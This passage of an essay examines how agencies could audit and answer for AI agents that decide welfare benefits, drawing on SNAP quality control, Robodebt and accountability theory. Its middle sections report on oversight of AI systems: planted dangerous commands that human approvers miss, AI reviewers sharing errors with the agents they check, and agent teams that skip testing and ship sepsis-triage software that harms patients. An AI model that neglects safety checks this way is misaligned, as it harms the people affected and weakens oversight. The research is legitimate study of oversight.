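The agency should therefore keep part of its sample random. It might choose 1,500 files by risk and 500 at random. If none of the 500 contained an error, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of its decisions were wrong. That still allows for up to 6,000 wrong decisions a year.

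### One fault, repeated until someone repairs it

A correlated error does more harm the longer it lasts. The number of people it harms is roughly:

*decisions per day × share affected by the fault × days until the agency repairs it*

At 4,000 decisions a day, a fault that affects 1 per cent of them produces 40 wrong decisions daily. If the agency takes 60 working days to detect and repair the fault, 2,400 people get a wrong decision, compared with 200 if it takes five days.

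Two hundred officials who each got 1 per cent of their cases wrong would also produce 40 wrong decisions a day. But their mistakes would be scattered, so a colleague who reviewed the file afresh would probably catch many of them, and a claimant who reapplied might get a different answer. Software that misjudges a tenant because he is in temporary work may refuse him every time he applies, along with everyone else in temporary work. Human errors can be correlated too, for example when every official follows the same mistaken manual.

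One repair to a shared fault corrects every later case, whereas the agency would have to retrain 200 officials who made the same error, and then train their replacements. Once examiners know the cause, they can also search the records for other cases that fit the pattern, if the log has the necessary fields.

How long a fault lasts depends on how much the agency samples. If examiners open 2,000 random files a year out of a million, each wrong decision has a 1 in 500 chance of being among them. On average, the first wrong decision they open will be the 500th that the fault has caused, however common the fault is. A fault that affects 1 in 100 decisions reaches 500 in about 12 working days, while one that affects 1 in 10,000 takes about five years. Appeals and complaints may reveal the fault sooner, but neither did so quickly in Australia, where the 964 unlawful cancellations built up over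 more than two years.

The agency can also reduce the other two factors. It could give a new version of the agent only 5 per cent of cases at first, which would cut 40 wrong decisions a day to two. When examiners suspect a fault, the agency could send every case of that type to officials while engineers look for the cause.

### Quality control in American food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which states run under federal rules, already has a large sampling regime. According to *SNAP Quality Control*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), states together review about 50,000 cases a year, and USDA then re-reviews about half. Reviewers interview households and check their circumstances against several sources, so they can find errors that reading the file alone would miss.

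eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, part of the US federal regulations, requires each state to draw two samples, one of households that receive benefits and one of decisions to deny, suspend or terminate benefits. A state where at least 60,000 households receive benefits must review 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to challenge the resulting error rate because of the sample's size. For the second sample, large states review 800 decisions, or 680 if they make the same promise. A state can't replace a selected household with another, so reviewers can't swap a difficult case for an easy one.

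These samples can measure a state's overall error rate, but they are too small to find rare faults reliably. A random sample of 1,020 cases has about a 10 per cent chance of including any case with a fault that affects 1 in 10,000. The regime is better at detecting large failures. The anti-hunger organisation FRAC (2026) says the biggest increases in error rates often follow flawed launches of new eligibility systems, which introduce errors and overwhelm the staff who would correct them.

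The national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). This figure adds overpayments and underpayments together, so they don't cancel out. In FRAC's example, a state issues $10 million in a month, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 too much to eligible ones, and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6 per cent. States at or above that rate will have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of their benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027.

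A high payment error rate can occur even when caseworkers were careful. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from an association of public human services agencies, notes that a review can happen months after the decision and use information the caseworker didn't have. An agency auditing an AI agent should also record separately whether the decision was wrong and whether the agent could have known.

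The payment error rate also leaves out small errors. The threshold for 2025 was $57, according to USDA. A fault that underpaid 100,000 households by $50 a month would therefore cost them $60 million a year without raising the rate.

Wrongful refusals don't count towards the payment error rate either. A separate measure covers denials, suspensions and terminations. In fiscal year 2024 it stood at 43.81 per cent, ranging from 7.07 per cent in South Dakota to 82.30 per cent in Georgia, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). The measure also counts unclear notices and missed deadlines, so it isn't the share of households that should have received benefits. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that in the previous year, when the rate was 44.5 per cent, the decision itself was wrong in 17 per cent of cases. Digital Government Hub notes that states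 face no penalty for improper denials or terminations. States therefore have a financial reason to refuse doubtful applicants, though these figures don't show whether they do.

States have also had reasons to make their results look better. In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general (USDA OIG) reported that all eight states it visited had used private consultants or review committees to explain away errors reviewers had found. It concluded that this process understated the national error rate, which had reached a record low of 3.2 per cent in 2013. The department's food and nutrition service objected that the auditors had ignored other possible reasons for the decline. But the department's own review found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, and it couldn't calculate a national rate for 2015, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. At the benefits agency, managers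 whose budget depends on the error rate should not decide what counts as an error.

### Human approval of every decision

Having an official approve each decision before it takes effect could catch errors sooner than sampling, but some US officials say their departments lack the staff. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the agriculture department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, FedScoop reports. He would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a good framework for managing risk.

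Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, made a similar argument about its motor carrier agency, which handles about 500,000 inspections a year. According to FedScoop, Saini said that unless people are taken out of the loop for such uses, "your human will always be your limiting factor".

Other officials disagree. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said, "We'll never take the human being out of the equation." Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said the agency's work is too complex for AI to replace people. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favours keeping people in the loop, and argued that someone who gives a gun to a child remains responsible for the consequences.

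The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because Saini was talking mainly about low-risk tasks, such as asking a haulage company for documents, while Swygert was objecting to the replacement of whole jobs. In the reported remarks, nobody discusses how many mistakes human approval catches.

How well human review works depends largely on how long reviewers have for each case. If the benefits agency assigned 20 officials to approve 4,000 decisions a day, each would have about two minutes per case, which is hardly enough to read the tenant's letter, let alone phone the employer.

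Reviewers may also trust the system too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This can happen even with fixed-rule software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical but plausible scenario in which a caseworker overlooks an error by Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits, because the tool appears simply to implement the law.

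Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how people check AI suggestions in a randomised experiment where 2,784 participants had to extract emissions figures from tables in company reports. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those favourable towards it, and paying for good performance had no consistent effect. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they became more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An agency could easily create the same problem by letting officials approve a suspension with one click but making them write a page to overrule it.

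Experience may make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study had no direct measure of code quality and could not establish the cause.

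An experiment by the AI company Anthropic avoids that problem because the researchers planted the error. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before it acted. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

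Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with its own automated check. The testers also had little at stake because they were not working on their own projects, and people deciding whether a family keeps its rent money may take more care. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on, and a wrongful suspension is much harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

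### Escalating fewer cases

An agency can instead have officials review only the cases that the agent or the validation check escalates. Fourteen officials who can spend half an hour on each of 200 suspensions a day would have about six minutes per case if 1,000 arrived. Valid decisions that the check stops by mistake also take up the officials' time.

An agent that escalates every case to a human reviewer could make decisions less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of cases. Fewer dangerous actions got through when the system escalated selectively than when it escalated everything. This result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan didn't test it on people. The simulation still shows why an agency should measure how its reviewers perform at different workloads before setting the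 escalation threshold.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests monitoring how often officials overrule the system, since an official who never does so may not be exercising any judgement. The override rate is less informative when errors are rare. If the agent is wrong in 1 case in 10,000, an attentive official who sees 200 ordinary cases a day would need to overrule it only about once every 50 working days, so a month without an override does not show that the official is inattentive.

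Planting invented cases with known errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, would be a better test. If an official misses most of them, the agency knows it can put little trust in the approvals, even if the agent has made no real mistakes that month. The article also suggests requiring written reasons for the highest-stakes decisions. Given Beck and colleagues' results, officials should have to give reasons for approving as well as for overruling, so that approving isn't easier. For the random part of its audit sample, the agency could also have officials decide each case before seeing the agent's answer.

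### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

A second AI model could review all 1,000,000 decisions without fatigue. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment was as effective late in a session as early on. But a second model is useful only if it correctly judges the cases where the agent makes mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had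 made the same mistake.

Voting among several models doesn't necessarily prevent repeated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent, but majority voting didn't reveal which one. A model's confidence may not reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to give shared wrong answers with high confidence, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

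Such figures don't prove that the models share a flaw in their training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement also depends on the question, since otherwise different models can choose the same plausible wrong option. The reason hardly matters to the tenant, whose payment stops if a letter about temporary work misleads both the agent and its reviewer.

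The agency also can't work out from the percentages how many mistakes a reviewer would miss. If the only choices are to suspend or not, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the agency needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong on the cases that the agent got wrong. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 mistakes a year and the reviewer is wrong on 5 per cent of all cases. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 500 of the mistakes. But a reviewer with the same overall error rate could be wrong on half of the agent's mistakes, and it would then miss 5,000.

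An AI reviewer also needs access to the facts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model as a reviewer of drafts about company accounts, some with planted errors, and let it look up lines in the original statement. The reviewer caught no errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. Each figure comes from only 25 faulty drafts. The reviewer also checked more when told that errors were common, so truthfully telling it that the agent is rarely wrong might lead it to check less. The agency should require its reviewer to compare the wage figure with a payslip, however good the agent's record is.

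### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding more agents can reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided up the work.

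With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An agency therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

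Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task, but the evidence was weaker for the news task. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts, so some of the labels may be wrong.

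The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap:

| Arrangement | Effect on the two software tasks |
|---|---|
| Review by other agents, including safety reviews | Unreliable |
| Group chat | Partial improvement for two models on the sepsis task, otherwise unreliable |
| Safety document written by the manager | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder as safety lead, with power to change any part | Often helped, but not with every model |
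| Safety lead and safety document together | Most reliable, though one model's gap on the news task closed only partly |

The document seems to have worked differently from the lead. It probably made agents' individual choices more cautious, but it did not make them test more. This difference may explain why the document and the lead worked best together. A similar combination was also the most effective when agents wrote consulting proposals in a separate task. None of the teams decided benefit claims, and all the models came from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers.

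A benefits agency could still have the same problem if one agent looks up the tenant's wages, another reads the letter, and a third stops the payment, but none checks whether a six-week job justifies suspending support. The agency could give one agent responsibility for the whole case, the power to halt it, and a written statement of what a safe decision requires.

The safety lead in the experiment ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so it probably helped by ensuring that checks happened rather than by adding knowledge. If the model misapplies the rule on temporary work, a lead agent running on that model will probably misapply it too. The agency would still need officials to decide a random sample of cases themselves, with enough time to read the letters.

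## Whether a traceable decision is an accountable one

Sampling and review may show the benefits agency that it wronged the tenant, but neither lets the tenant make anyone explain or reverse the decision. That requires accountability, which *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

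People often confuse accountability with transparency or control. Publishing information makes an agency transparent, even if no forum ever examines what it publishes. Control covers every way of directing conduct, including orders and laws issued in advance, and many of these never require anyone to justify their conduct. In Bovens's terms, a log helps with transparency and a validation check is a form of control, so an agency could have both without being accountable to anyone.

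Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but still get people their money back, and audit offices usually rely on parliament to put pressure on a minister.

### From recorded to answerable

Sekar's proposition P3 holds that built-in validation and records strengthen accountability. *Autonomous Administrative Intelligence* goes further elsewhere, saying that immutable records maintain accountability in place of "discretionary reporting". The argument seems to be:

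1. The system records every administrative action and the rule that authorised it.
2. Nobody can alter the record, and people entitled to inspect it can do so.
3. Those people can therefore establish what the system did and whether its rules allowed it.

*Therefore the administration is accountable.*

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They establish only what other people can find out, and accountability also requires somebody to answer to those people. The argument needs further premises: that someone has to justify the decision and the rule behind it, that a forum can question and judge that person, and that the judgment may have consequences.

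The tenant's log might show wages of €1,300, a limit of €1,200 and a passed check, but those entries can't show that it was right to treat a six-week job like a permanent one. The agent could generate a justification, but it has no money, office or reputation to lose if a tribunal rejects its reasoning. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) recommends governing powerful agents like critical infrastructure, with narrow permissions and trial runs in a disposable environment. It argues that deciding whether an AI system deserves blame is not the main task of governance. This is good advice for preventing harm, but people still have to answer for infrastructure when it fails.

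The best defence of P3 builds on Sekar's concession that legitimate administration needs ways to contest and appeal decisions. Sekar proposes to encode escalation rights, human override and appeal pathways in the system. At the benefits agency, the check could block every suspension until the tenant had received written reasons and the name of an official with power to reverse it. It could also restart the payment when the tenant appealed. A busy manager can ignore an appeal procedure in a handbook more easily than one the payment system enforces.

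Good records also make forums more effective, as the subpostmasters' lack of evidence showed. Members of the public don't all have to read the records themselves. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that an administration can be accountable to the public indirectly, through auditors. Bovens notes that officials who expect scrutiny often adjust their conduct beforehand, so a reliable record might improve even decisions that no forum examines.

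This defence is persuasive, but it supports a weaker claim than Sekar's. Software can confirm that the agency sent reasons, but not that the reasons were good. It can also pass an appeal to an official, but it can't make the official take it seriously. The infrastructure would help people hold one another to account, but it could not take over accountability from managers, as Sekar suggests it could.

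### Perfect records and no appeal

Suppose the benefits agency has solved every technical problem discussed so far. Its log is complete and true, outside witnesses can detect any alteration, and its check applies the rules without error. The tenant receives a message that reads, "We have suspended your payment." The message gives no reasons, the agency hears no appeals, and no official can reverse the suspension.

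In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli (2026) discusses a similar hypothetical case based on events in the Netherlands. A restaurant owner called Mrs Ratatouille applies through a government platform for a pandemic bonus. The platform displays a page saying she doesn't qualify, without giving a reason or letting her correct her application. When she asks the office responsible, it tells her the page was a formal denial. She can't tell whether she lost the bonus because of a typing error. Conticelli concludes that a rejection without reasons or a hearing would probably be open to administrative or judicial review.

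By the same standards, the agency with perfect records breaches at least three duties:

- *To hear the tenant.* Nobody invited the tenant to respond before the money stopped.
- *To give reasons.* The message doesn't mention the wages, the limit or the letter.
- *To provide a remedy.* Even an official who agreed with the tenant could do nothing.

The agency may also breach data-protection law. The GDPR generally forbids making decisions that significantly affect people solely by automated processing, and its exceptions require safeguards. Conticelli notes that a fully automated procedure would therefore be problematic in almost every EU country. Some Spanish regions, such as Catalonia, allow full automation only for decisions that involve no discretion.

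A hearing would still have a point even if the agency's check never made a mistake. The check only shows that a decision follows the rules, and the tenant may want to argue that a rule is unlawful or shouldn't apply to a six-week job. There is also a democratic argument that people subject to public power are owed a justification even when the decision is correct. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* considers arguments of this kind, which don't depend on accountability producing better results.

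### Robodebt and the rulings that did not bind

Appeals alone may not be enough, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. The Department of Human Services (DHS) developed the scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to 2010. It began in 2015 and relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year even though benefits depended on each fortnight's income.

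Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while truthfully reporting no income. The tax office would record A$26,000 for the year. The scheme would average this over 26 fortnights and treat the resulting A$1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits. It would then demand repayment of money the person did not owe, even though the tax record was correct and the arithmetic was easy to trace.

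DHS had warnings about the scheme. The New Daily (2023) reports legal advice from 2014 that income averaging would not be lawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. People also appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn a debt. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an interview with a minister of a later government. The minister said the royal commission had counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal objected to averaging.

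The Canberra Times reports that another 114 tribunal decisions accepted averaging, but the royal commission found that these had not considered the relevant law as Carney had. DHS did not appeal against Carney's decisions. In the commission's words, it "felt free to reject the reasoning", and it continued to use averaging. An appeal would have sent the question to the tribunal's second tier, where a ruling against DHS would have been harder to ignore.

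The official who managed the appeals branch told the commission she had not read a key tribunal ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person, and the branch needed to find only the ones that rejected its method.

In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts solely by averaging, and that year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government settled with victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. Several people had taken their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

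*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published in July 2023, found that averaging as DHS used it did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. The report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), it also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner, two of the bodies that should have acted as forums. In its response, the Australian Government held former ministers ultimately responsible and accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

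The tribunal met most of Bovens's conditions. It could question DHS, pass judgement and cancel the debt under review, but DHS faced no consequence for continuing to create other debts in the same way. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* is right that one correction to an algorithm can apply to every case, but somebody has to be obliged to make it. Georgetown Law (2026) argues more generally that court-centred accountability no longer suits government on this scale.

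A benefits agency could adopt a rule that when a tribunal rejects a method, the agency must appeal within a fixed time or stop using it. In the meantime, an automated check would send every affected case to an official. Such a rule would have mattered in 2017. Software could enforce most of it once someone had recorded the ruling, but a regulator or court would still need the power to act if the agency left the ruling out of its system.

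Personal consequences took much longer. A sealed chapter of the commission's report recommended that several bodies investigate individuals. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the chapter is now public and all the investigations are complete. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers one of them. After it was published, the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) called for a law requiring transparency, safeguards and oversight for automated government decisions.

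### Compensation for the 964

The question of redress arose again with Australia's later welfare cancellations. These became unlawful when Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the legislation but the software stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined how DEWR, the employment department, treated the 964 people affected. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of them, compared with 16 per cent of people using the employment service.

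DEWR chose to compensate people only if officials using their discretion lawfully would not have cancelled their payments. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people and paid 604 of them a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. DEWR found enough evidence for most of these people in its own records. It asked 361 others for more information about events, some of them over three years old.

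Only 54 of the 361 supplied any, and 37 of those succeeded. The people who replied may have had stronger cases than the rest, but a success rate of 69 per cent suggests that failing to reply was a poor sign that someone had no claim. DEWR's first letter didn't help, because it didn't give the date of the cancellation or the reasons for it. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so by December.

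The Ombudsman found this process unfair because it put the burden on people who had done nothing to cause the error. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) accepted the recommendations that applied to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). In October 2026, DEWR began sending a new round of invitations, which also covers other incorrect cancellations. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* explains that people can now claim for financial and non-financial losses together, with only the minimum necessary evidence. This is a clear improvement, though people still have to apply.

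### Decisions by outside providers

The Ombudsman also examined the decisions that had put people at risk of cancellation. DEWR pays outside organisations, known as providers, to help people find work. Providers also decide whether someone had a valid reason for missing an appointment and, if not, record a demerit. Services Australia, which makes the payments, doesn't review demerits, so a person who disputes one has to go back to the provider or complain to DEWR.

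Services Australia assesses whether people with five demerits are capable of meeting their requirements. This assessment determines who enters the penalty zone, but nobody can appeal against it. Of 3,820 people assessed between July and September 2024, 51 per cent were found not capable of meeting the requirements their providers had set. The most common reason was information that the person had not disclosed before.

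Providers were also often wrong about people already in the penalty zone. Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27 per cent of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the person. Many people had been ill or had confused one requirement with another. Payments in the penalty zone stop as soon as a provider reports a failure, so many of these people probably went without money while they proved they had an excuse. The Ombudsman recommended giving people five days to respond before stopping their payments.

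The consequences for providers were light. In two years DEWR issued 11 warning notices and one performance improvement plan, and found breaches by a handful of providers, though it also recovered A$7.07 million. In 2023–24 alone, providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times. DEWR later declined to extend 10 of 176 licences, a more serious sanction that in some cases came after years of poor performance.

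DEWR could not say how many provider decisions people challenged, or what happened to their complaints, because its system didn't store this information in a usable form. A benefits agency that buys an AI agent could easily repeat this mistake by logging all of the agent's actions but recording very little about who objected. The log should link each complaint and appeal to the original decision, and record how it was resolved and any change the agency made afterwards.

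### What a claimant needs to contest a decision

A claimant first needs to know that there is a decision to challenge. Services Australia's template letter for cancellations mentioned the right of review in small print at the end. The letter was labelled a notice of a decision under social security law, but it did not explain that a tribunal could therefore review the decision. In one of four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff examined, the official imposed a penalty without mentioning review.

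Claimants also need reasons specific to their own case. The template stated only that the person had no reasonable excuse, so someone who had been in hospital could not tell whether the official had disbelieved this or never heard about it. Officials explained their decisions by telephone, but the Ombudsman wanted the reasons in writing too, so that people could understand them without pressure and show them to an adviser.

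In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much explanation EU data-protection law requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

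The court linked this explanation to the customer's right to contest the decision. It also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Conticelli notes that countries still differ over this balance when private companies develop the algorithms that public bodies use.

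The benefits agency could apply the ruling by writing to the tenant: "The wage register shows that you earned €1,300 in March. The limit is €1,200. If you had earned €1,200 or less, we would have continued your payment." A tenant who had earned less would see the mistake immediately. If the suspension also depended on the agent's judgement that the letter didn't prove when the job would end, the agency should say so and explain what proof would have changed the result. It would have to test that explanation by rerunning the case.

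An explanation helps only if the claimant can act on it. The tenant needs time to reply before the rent is due, free advice if the law is complicated, and a reviewer who can restore the payment. The reviewer should also be able to question the rule, or at least refer it to someone who can. Otherwise a tenant whose wages are correctly recorded will lose every appeal, even if it is unreasonable to count wages from a temporary job.

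### Who answers when nobody decided

Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it. Autonomous agents make this worse because the last hand may not belong to a person. If an agent wrongly suspends the tenant's payment, there are four main candidates:

| Who might answer | Reason to choose them | Difficulty |
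|---|---|---|
| The official who set the rules | Decided how the system treats temporary work | Never saw the tenant's file, and may have left |
| The agency | Holds the legal power and can repay the tenant | Individuals can hide behind it |
| The vendor | Built the agent and may know its faults | Usually answers to the agency under a contract, not to the tenant |
| The nominal reviewer | Approved the suspension | May have had two minutes and only part of the file |

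Bovens distinguishes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility. It can hold the organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or any member for what the whole organisation did, or each person for their own contribution. Courts often choose the organisation so they don't have to work out which official did what. Bovens considers individual responsibility the fairest basis for punishment, and blaming any member for what the whole organisation did is hard to defend outside small bodies such as cabinets.

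These approaches can work together because compensation and blame serve different purposes. The tenant should be able to claim compensation from the agency without first finding out whether the model, the rule or the wage register was at fault. The agency can then recover money from the vendor if the contract allows it. The Ombudsman took a similar view of DEWR, which kept overall responsibility for the decisions it had delegated to providers. An agency should keep at least as much responsibility when it buys a decision from a software company as when it buys one from a provider.

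The nominal reviewer is the most contentious candidate for who should be held accountable. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that governments wrongly assume they have preserved accountability by putting a person at the end of the process, an error Santoro calls the "oversight fallacy". By the time that person is involved, others have chosen the system's objectives, data and trade-offs. In a hypothetical example, a city's AI system sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra police record more incidents, so the system sends still more police. A reviewer could approve each deployment without finding anything wrong with it.

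Santoro would set limits, before the system runs, on what it may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone, and when someone must review or stop it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) similarly warns that systems that rank, summarise and draft can gain the practical power to govern while officials keep only the formal authority. Australia's cancellations support this criticism, because they were unlawful even though officials had looked at every case.

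Late review can correct facts about individuals even when it fails to detect a bad rule. Under the same framework, officials who spoke to people late in the process rejected 27 per cent of the alleged failures, often because of an illness or a misunderstanding that no designer could have known about. Santoro's proposals keep human review for some high-stakes cases, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a reviewer's signature proves.

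Bovens's definition suggests a further objection to Santoro's idea of moving accountability upstream by building political authorisation into the system. Limits set in advance are a form of control, and they make someone accountable only if a forum can later question the people who chose them. The forum could be a parliamentary committee that asks why the agency counts temporary work as it does and can demand a change. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* points out that many such problems also arise without computers, so parliaments and courts have experience of examining policies as well as single decisions.

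A reviewer should answer only for what they had the time, information and authority to change. An official who read a tenant's letter and ignored it should have to explain why. If the official had two minutes to review the case and the screen didn't show the letter, the manager who set the workload and the people who approved the screen should answer instead.
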